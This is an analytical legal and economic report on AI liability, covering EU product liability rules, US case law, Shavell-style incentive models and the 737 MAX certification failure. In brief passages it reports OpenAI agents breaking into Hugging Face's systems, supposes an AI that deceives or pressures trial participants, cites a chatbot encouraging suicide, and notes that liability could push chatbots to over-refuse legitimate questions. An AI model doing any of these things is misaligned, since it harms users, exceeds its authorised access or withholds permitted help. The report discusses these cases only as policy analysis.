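The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For stand-alone uses, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the original timetable would have raised costs too much.

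Missing standards are a serious problem in this system. Under Section A, a manufacturer whose sector law allows self-assessment on the basis of standards keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Without them, it has to go to a notified body, which has to judge the system without an agreed technical benchmark.

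Some of the delay's effects will outlast 2028, because the extra year lets more designs into the market under the old rules. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the AI Act's requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

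Moving machinery to Section B did not produce the missing standards. The European Commission and the standards bodies have been reviewing about 670 machinery standards, and the Commission expects to attach restrictions to those that fall short of new requirements, including those on AI. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on the AI Act's, which are also late. Even the question of when a sensor may replace a physical guard is still unsettled. France told the April meeting that a draft revision of a basic machine safety standard would allow alternatives to guards that the Machinery Regulation appears to rule out.

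### How far the decision supports the sufficiency claim

Legislators accepted that machinery doesn't need a separate AI statute, which is a success for people who think existing regulators and procedures can handle AI. But the sufficiency claim also implies that the existing rules are adequate, and legislators rejected that part twice.

Machinery law is taking over from the AI Act because legislators have changed it to deal with AI and have ordered more changes. They first changed it in 2023, when they replaced the 2006 machinery directive with a regulation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) had noted that the directive assumed a driver or operator and set no requirements for autonomous machines. It also questioned whether makers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Legislators ordered further AI rules in the Omnibus, even though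 the 2023 Regulation had not yet begun to apply.

The different treatment of medical devices is harder to justify on safety grounds. Most AI medical devices already need assessment by a notified body, according to Taylor Wessing, while makers of most machinery assess it themselves. If the decision had depended on how strict existing checks were, devices would have had a stronger case than machinery for leaving Section A. One defence of the decision is that the main device regulations date from 2017 and medical AI raises harder questions of bias. But MedTech Europe attributes the industrial exemption to sustained pressure from Germany, and says the Council insisted on keeping both sets of duties for devices. Bargaining probably influenced the outcome at least as much as any comparison of the two laws.

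This arrangement may not last. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where Section A laws already provide equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for medical AI.

The machinery solution is also hard to copy for AI that belongs to no particular sector. The Regulation defines a machine as an assembly of parts joined "for a specific application", and the machine's makers and examiners judge its safety against that application. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable sector law that could take over from the AI Act.

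For one danger from such systems, the Omnibus instead added an AI-specific ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids companies to supply AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks safeguards adequate against foreseeable misuse. Legislators borrowed this test from product safety law, but they needed a new AI rule to apply it.

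## Liability statutes and the question whether software is a product

Certification law applies before anyone is hurt, but after an injury, the victim's claim can depend on whether the law counts software as a product or a service. European Union legislation treats software, including AI systems, as a product from 9 December 2026. American courts still decide the question case by case, and sometimes feature by feature.

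Suppose a navigation app with an AI assistant gives a cyclist spoken directions. The company releases an update that stops the app from checking for road closures. The app then directs her onto a road the city has closed for repairs, where she rides into a trench, breaks her wrist and wrecks her bicycle.

### What depends on the classification

If the app is a product, the plaintiff has to show that it was defective. If it is a service, she usually has to prove negligence in writing, testing or releasing the update, and the company holds most of the evidence for that.

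American courts distinguished products from services when they adopted strict liability because, Sharkey explains, judges did not want to impose it on people who sell their judgment to clients, such as doctors, accountants, architects and travel agents. The app does the work of a human guide, but the company sends the same software to everyone, as a manufacturer would. The usual reasons for strict liability, such as the maker's ability to test the product and spread the cost of accidents, therefore apply well to the app.

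The advantage of suing over a product is limited, at least in the United States, because most courts would treat a software flaw as a design defect and apply the risk-utility test, which Sharkey calls "negligence-inflected". Still, courts applying that test examine the software itself rather than the developer's often opaque practices. Component makers can also be liable under product law, and in Sharkey's view these could include the developer of a general-purpose model that another company builds into its app.

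### Mushrooms, bail and social media

Section 19 of the third *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services cannot. Software is hard to classify under this definition because it is intangible but sold in identical copies.

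The leading case on whether intangible things are products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when choosing wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts, so the negligence claim failed too.

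But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. This remark was not part of the holding, but it helps anyone suing over a navigation app.

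*Rodgers v. Christie* (Third Circuit, 2020), by contrast, held that an algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law. The state's courts used the scoring tool, developed by a charitable foundation, to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court if released before trial. A woman sued after a man who had been released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. The court reasoned that the tool was not distributed commercially and that its information and recommendations were not similar to tangible property. A company that sells its software could not rely on the first reason but might be able to rely on the second, although the ruling is non-precedential and does not bind later panels.

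In November 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, examined the functions of social media platforms separately instead of classifying each platform as a product or a service. Young users and their families had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the companies had designed their platforms to be addictive. The companies disputed the plaintiffs' argument that the platforms were products, saying they were services. For each function, the judge asked whether it resembled a feature of a tangible product and whether the complaint was really about ideas or content. She let product claims proceed over functions such as parental controls, age checks and tools for limiting time online. Other claims, including some about recommendation algorithms, failed under Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for publishing what others post.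 A Florida judge also separated an app's design from its ideas in the 2025 *Garcia* ruling on a chatbot.

Sharkey would replace the tangibility test. She thinks courts should allow a product claim when something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, as the car did in the early twentieth century. This fits the history of the law, but courts would have to predict how widespread the harm will be before deciding whether something is a product. A specialised AI tool with 200 users could injure one of them as badly as a widely used tool could, but its maker could argue that product law did not apply.

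### The cyclist in an American court

The cyclist's lawyer would rely on the chart cases and describe the defect as a failed function, since the app was supposed to exclude closed roads and no longer did. The company would cite *Rodgers* and call the route a recommendation. On the function-by-function approach, the cyclist has the better argument. Her argument would be weaker if the assistant had passed on another user's tip that the road was a pleasant shortcut, because those facts would be closer to the mushroom book case and the company could also invoke Section 230.

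If the judge accepts that the app is a product, and the state requires a reasonable alternative design, the plaintiff can point to the version that the update replaced, which was feasible and did check for closures. She might also argue that the update departed from the company's own specification and was therefore a manufacturing defect, which carries strict liability. The company would answer that every user received the same code, so any defect is in the design.

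If the judge decides that the app is a service, the plaintiff could still win by showing, for example, that the company released the update without testing it against known closures. Under American procedure, she could demand the test records once the suit survives a motion to dismiss. Whether the app is a product or a service would therefore matter less here than if the company had tested the update carefully and it had failed anyway.

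### The European directive, article by article

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

Article 4 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A free app is covered if the company supplies it in the course of business. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

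The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. This matches *Krone-Verlag*, a 2021 case in which the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The exclusion largely doesn't affect navigation, because the directive lists the continuous supply of traffic data as a "related service". Such a service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. The cyclist could therefore hold the company liable even if the fault lay in a closure feed the company had bought from someone else.

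A chatbot's answer is harder to classify. It could count as information, like the horseradish column, or as the behaviour of the software, which under the directive can cause damage "through its execution". The second reading seems better when the program itself composed the answer, but the text leaves the question open, so the courts will have to decide.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include a lapse of concentration, so the company could not assume that a tired cyclist would notice every sign. A warning on the start screen to obey road signs would not make an otherwise defective app safe. The cyclist could not prove that the app was defective solely by showing that the company had released a better version.

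Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, even if the system learned that behaviour on its own.

Under one of the defences in Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a related service or a missing safety update within its control. The navigation company supplied the update, so it could not defend itself by showing that the app had no defect when the cyclist first installed it.

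The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is whether the defect was discoverable using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. The relevant time includes the period when the product was under the company's control. A published road closure was easy to discover. With a large neural network, a developer may say that nobody could have predicted the specific failure, while the claimant may reply that everyone knew such systems fail in this general way. Courts will have to choose between those descriptions of the defect, and the choice could decide many AI cases. Article 18 allows member states to remove this defence, within limits.

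Under Articles 9 and 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It then presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect.

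Another presumption is meant for technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under the recitals, which mention machine learning, a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The cyclist may not need the one for complex cases, because the change log and the old version would probably show what happened. It would help more when even the developer can't explain a system's output.

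**Article 6** limits the losses. The cyclist's possible losses show where the boundaries are.

| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Broken wrist, and wages lost while it heals | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Bicycle used for leisure and for paid deliveries | Yes |
| Bicycle used only for paid deliveries | No |
| Private photos destroyed by the update | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
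| A lost contract because the app made her late, without injury | No |
| A leak of her location history | No, though data protection law may apply |

The company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to her. A builder's failure to light the trench does not reduce the company's liability either, although a court may reduce her award if she carelessly rode around a barrier.

### Which countries are ready

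Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

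Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the law had passed. It covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), which was written for German consumers. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by a communications professional who builds his own software.

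Delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on an unimplemented directive when suing a private company. National judges must interpret their existing law in line with the directive where the wording of that law allows, and a victim may sometimes have a claim against the state. In the meantime, a cyclist in Salzburg may have to argue over how the old rules apply to software, while one in Munich can rely on clear rules.

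National laws will differ even after every member state has transposed the directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will keep that defence except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a threshold that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", though the directive may not permit this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

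The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction changed by one day. Apps already on sale stay under the 1985 law unless they are substantially modified, which makes them new products. An update or continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, but only if it changes the risk and meets further conditions. If the cyclist's app dates from 2024, the company could argue that the old law still applies because the update was routine, but it would have to explain why an update that broke a safety function was minor.

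### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The revised directive doesn't cover many losses that AI can cause, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, purely financial loss and any loss suffered by companies. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these, but withdrew it in 2025.

That proposal covered fault-based claims against both users and makers of AI systems. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If the claimant proved fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the system's output.

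Suppose a bank refuses a self-employed courier a loan because a credit-scoring system scored him too low. The product directive doesn't cover his loss because it is purely financial. Under the withdrawn proposal, he would still have had to prove that the bank or the developer broke a duty, but he might not have had to prove how the breach affected the score. National law now governs both questions. The proposal also left each country to decide which losses deserve compensation, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. German tort law, for example, restricts compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness much more than French law does.

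The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should be able to do the same with AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

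The revised directive already treats an app that injures someone much like an exploding charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it seems. The directive leaves gaps for other kinds of harm and for harm that happens before a product reaches the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents raised the question of who is responsible during testing. A company like Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, could not use the directive anyway, because only natural persons can claim for their own damage.

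A different weakness in Kokalari's answer is that the AI Act sets public duties, and compliance with them doesn't compensate a victim. A breach can help in a product liability case by triggering the presumption of a defect, but few breaches can do this until the duties for high-risk systems begin, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### India's statute and a bill in Congress

A legislature can make it less important whether software is a product, as India's did in its Consumer Protection Act of 2019. The Act's product liability chapter covers manufacturers, sellers and "product service providers", who provide a service related to a product. These providers can be liable for faulty or deficient service, or for inadequate instructions or warnings. If the navigation assistant came with a bicycle computer, a court could examine the assistant's directions as a service without first deciding whether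 software is a product.

The Act also leaves a gap because it excludes free services, and many navigation apps and chatbots cost nothing to use. Claimants would have to argue that they paid in some other way, such as with their data. The European directive avoids that dispute by covering free products that a business supplies.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured people could sue. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. States could keep stronger protections. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass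 before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

For the cyclist, the bill would remove the argument over *Winter* and *Rodgers*. She would still have to prove a defect, without any equivalent of the European presumption for technically complex cases.

### Did legislators extend the law or clarify it?

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) treats the two European proposals, one adopted and one not, as signs of "growing institutional recognition of a structural liability gap". If legislators had to change the law to cover AI, that might suggest the earlier law did not cover it, which would count against the coverage claim.

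The usual reply is that the directive only clarified the law. The recitals support this, since they say that the status of software "should be clarified" in the interest of legal certainty. But the European Parliament's own summary says that the directive "extends" the definition of a product to software, and the recitals also state that new technologies had caused inconsistency and uncertainty about what "product" meant. On the fairest reading, the old law covered AI inside a physical product, such as a car or a robot arm, because the whole machine was plainly a product. Whether it covered stand-alone software was doubtful, and a victim could not know before suing.

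The reply also explains only part of the reform. A table at the end of the directive matches its articles to those of the 1985 directive and shows no predecessor for the disclosure duty, the presumptions or compensation for lost data. These rules affect whether a victim can win, so they are evidence against the claim that existing law is sufficient more than the claim that it covers AI. However, the recitals also give medicines and medical devices as examples of cases where proof is difficult, so some of these changes would have made sense without AI.

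The proposals that failed are weaker evidence than Tran suggests. The Commission withdrew one before any legislature had adopted it, and the fact that two senators wanted to call AI a product is little evidence of what American judges would decide without their bill. The argument can also continue in Europe despite the reform, because the 1985 law still governs products already on the market. Claims under that law can arise for ten years after a product's release, so courts may still be deciding in 2036 whether old software was a product.

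## Economic theory: when liability makes a producer careful, and when it does not

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends partly on facts that a statute can't control, such as how much money the company has.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better. The first is who knows more about the risk. A homeowner felling a tree knows where the neighbour's garage stands, while an agency may know more about a slow poison. The second is whether the person who causes the harm can pay for it. The third is whether victims would sue, which they may not do if they can't trace the cause or if each has lost only a little. The fourth is administrative cost, which favours liability because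 courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to check careful companies too.

### How much precaution a lawsuit buys

The effect of limited assets is easiest to see with numbers. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *H* the harm it would cause in dollars, *A* the assets the maker could pay with, and *q* the probability that victims would sue and win. The maker can lower *p* by spending an amount *x* on precautions. For society, the best choice is the one with the lowest total of precaution costs and expected harm:

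x + p × H

A maker that cares only about money, and is strictly liable, minimises a different total:

x + p × q × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a company with $5 billion makes heaters that could cause $200 million of fire damage. The chance of this is 2 percent if the company takes no precautions. A basic safety programme costs $10,000 and cuts the chance to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50,000 and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200,000 and cuts it to 0.1 percent. Victims would win their lawsuits 90 percent of the time.

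Now suppose an AI developer, also with $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of harm. It has the same three options, but each costs a thousand times as much. The developer's figures, except the 90 percent, come from a footnote in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

With the basic programme, the heater company's expected liability is 1% × 90% × $200 million, or $1.8 million, close to the expected harm of $2 million. The developer's expected liability is 1% × 90% × $5 billion, or $45 million, far below the expected harm of $2 billion. The table adds the cost of each programme.

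| Programme | Heaters: total for society | Heaters: total for the maker | AI: total for society | AI: total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $3.6 million | $4 billion | $90 million |
| Basic | $2.01 million | $1.81 million | $2.01 billion | **$55 million** |
| Advanced | $1.05 million | $0.95 million | $1.05 billion | $72.5 million |
| Comprehensive | **$0.4 million** | **$0.38 million** | **$0.4 billion** | $204.5 million |

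The heater company buys the comprehensive programme, which is also best for society. The developer buys only the basic one, which saves it about $150 million but leaves society about $1.6 billion worse off.

In this example, liability would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme once its assets passed about $42 billion, far less than $200 billion, because the final reduction in risk would then be worth the cost.

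Safety rules have a different weakness, which is that one standard may not suit every company. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a regulator can't see how much harm each company might cause and so has to set the same standard for all of them. In his example, companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard makes each spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for the safer companies and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability alone works better than this standard if each company has $70,000 and victims sue 65 percent of the time, but worse if each has $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

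Using liability and regulation together is often best. In the $70,000 case, the regulator can lower the standard to $76 because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more anyway. The published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally an advantage.

In the basic model, liability alone achieves the ideal result only if companies know their own risks, victims are certain to sue, and every company can pay in full. In practice, existing liability law could be enough without fully meeting these conditions, because a regulator costs money and a small shortfall in care may not justify one, but the developer's shortfall in the table is not small.

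### Damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make developers pay damages for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or pressures 100 people into joining. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim, on top of the $100,000 each. Some developers could pay that amount now, whereas nobody could collect $1 trillion from them after a catastrophe.

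Existing law makes this difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the actual loss, such as the multiple of 200 here. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

The award may also be too small. If a developer thinks before release that such a near miss has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but the developer may not have $20 billion. Weil accepts a limit of this kind in *Your AI Breaks It?* Punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

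Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, a problem Weil acknowledged in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the damages on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the larger risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that courts are unlikely to find such links reliably. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, with fees from developers funding safety research, but notes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe either.

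Weil's other proposed fix is compulsory liability insurance, with required coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance raises *A*, and the premium makes the developer pay for the risk from the day it releases the system. But a premium encourages care only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and rare catastrophes produce few claims to learn from. An insurer that will never have to pay also has little reason to demand safety, so insurance must be backed by liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

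Existing insurance may already cover smaller losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect current policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far. For larger losses, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying nuclear power law, which caps the operator's liability and requires insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He considers this tolerable for nuclear plants, because regulators know how to make them safe, but not for advanced AI, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

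### Strict liability or a stronger negligence rule

Weil also thinks negligence law requires too little of developers. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a developer that carries out all the usual tests will probably owe nothing if a criminal gets past its safeguards. Weil would apply the strict liability that already covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as using dynamite or keeping tigers. Developers would then have a reason to look for better precautions than the usual ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill along these lines for the most powerful AI systems.

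Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to strict liability for general-purpose AI models. He argues that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause while much of the benefit goes to others. If a developer is liable whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses, it may make its chatbot refuse too many legitimate questions. Weil would address this by subsidizing the benefits. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could determine which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. That label traditionally applies to uncommon activities, but powerful models are spreading quickly. The ability to find software flaws can also help either defenders or attackers.

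He adds that negligence works better when a company can't pay for the damage. Suppose a developer has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would cost the developer everything it has, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release and owes nothing.

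The earlier table supports him only in part. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would buy it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than the $55 million total for the basic programme. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one and accept the risk of being sued. Even if it took no precautions, its expected liability would be only $90 million, less than half the price of the comprehensive programme. While its assets stay at $5 billion, no rule that makes the developer pay only after the catastrophe can make it buy the comprehensive programme.

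Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care in more cases of financial or emotional harm, for example when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer. And if a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the malfunction alone would be enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury. In reply to Weil's example of the SUV driver, Ramakrishnan says negligence can cover the decision to release a product at all. Courts have said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

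Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism, which applies to every form of liability, is that Shavell's model treats what each side knows as fixed, when the threat of lawsuits can change it. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can later use against it, possibly to win punitive damages, so it may prefer not to investigate. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim may also take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose and a successful new product might save it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or hire independent evaluators, but concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

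The best rule may also vary by use. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting and the type of harm. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that whether to impose liability without fault depends on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He would not impose it on AI financial advisers, because they can't prevent a market fall, which hurts all their clients at once.

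### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Regulation and liability work well together in Shavell's model because a company that meets the regulator's standard can still be liable for harm. American law on medical devices often removes that liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pre-empts most state injury claims over a device. Makers don't get the same protection when they take a lighter route to market by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

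A reasonable argument for the rule is that the FDA weighs a device's risks against its benefits for all patients, while a jury sees one patient whom the device injured. But the FDA grants full approval before a device is widely used, when nobody knows all the risks, and AI software may change after approval.

The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that Sharkey would let a claim proceed if the plaintiff has evidence of a risk that the FDA did not consider when it approved the device. Suppose the FDA approved software that reads lung scans, knowing that it misses 3 percent of tumours. A patient whose tumour was missed could not sue over that error rate. But if the software misses far more tumours in patients with metal implants, and the FDA never looked at such patients, one of them whose tumour was missed could sue.

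This would partly correct the maker's incentive not to look for such problems. It would have a reason to find and report them, because it would be protected only against claims over risks that the agency had weighed. Courts would still have to decide which risks the FDA had actually considered, and a maker could try to gain protection by burying a danger in a very long file.

AI developers could get similar protection without a government review. A California bill, SB 813, proposed to shield developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards. If those standards were weak, the bill would remove the threat of lawsuits when it was most needed.

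### Can courts set the standard?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it is too early to rely on lawsuits. The norms of careful development are still forming, and judges without technical training could shape the technology in ways they don't intend. He doubts that states have the staff to enforce their own AI laws, or that there are enough qualified auditors. Differing state laws would add to the burden Lyons described for small companies, and some developers might produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. He wants Congress to set uniform rules.

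In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a reply republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that government's lack of expertise is a reason to use liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developers, who know the most. Regulators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write a rule, but a court can wait for an actual injury. Weil adds that basic negligence rules are similar across states, and that strict liability gives companies no list of requirements that could vary by state.

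Weil's reply works well for ordinary injuries under strict liability, where a court doesn't have to decide how a developer should have trained its model. It is weaker for the near-miss damages he proposes, which require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil answers that regulators must make the same estimate earlier, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair point about regulators, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

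### The numbers the theory needs

Theory can't supply the real values of *p*, *q* and *A*. For familiar products, accident records can give a usable estimate of *p* if we also know how much people use the product. There are no such records for an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether the danger is serious.

*q* depends on the injury. It may be high when a car hits someone and very low when a system slightly harms a million people, none of whom would find a lawsuit worthwhile. Liability can therefore fail for small, scattered harms as well as for catastrophes, even if the company is rich. Jury awards such as the one against Tesla show what a winning claimant can get, but not how many injured people never sue or settle for little.

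Even *A* is hard to measure. A leading developer may be worth far more than the $5 billion in the example, but much of that value depends on future sales, which a catastrophe could wipe out before the victims collect. Insurance adds to what the developer can pay, up to the policy's limit. The managers who decide on precautions also have their own money and reputations at stake, which may make them more careful than the formula predicts, or more willing to take risks once the company is in trouble.

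## Approval records: what checks before sale caught and missed in aircraft and medical devices

Unlike table saws and chatbots, airliners and many medical devices need a regulator's permission before anyone can sell them. The law plainly covers the software inside them, so their safety records mostly test the sufficiency claim where it should be strongest. The best-known failure involved a small piece of flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

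### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines tend to push the nose up further. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots make the same adjustment, called trim, with a switch on the control column.

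Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's nose-down travel. Each time a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

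In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air jet leaving Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines jet near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people, 189 in the first and 157 in the second, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

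### Why the certification review missed the danger

Aviation rules tolerate a failure only if it is rare enough for the damage it could do. These are the three most serious classes.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, possibly a few deaths | About once in 10 million flight hours |
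| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. This allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor, which is prohibited for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the trim moving and stop it within about four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so it was relying on them to contain malfunctions in a system they did not know about.

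An earlier flight gave the assumption some support. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, though they had a third pilot in the cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that triggered it. On the real flights that fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had a much harder problem to diagnose than the test pilots did.

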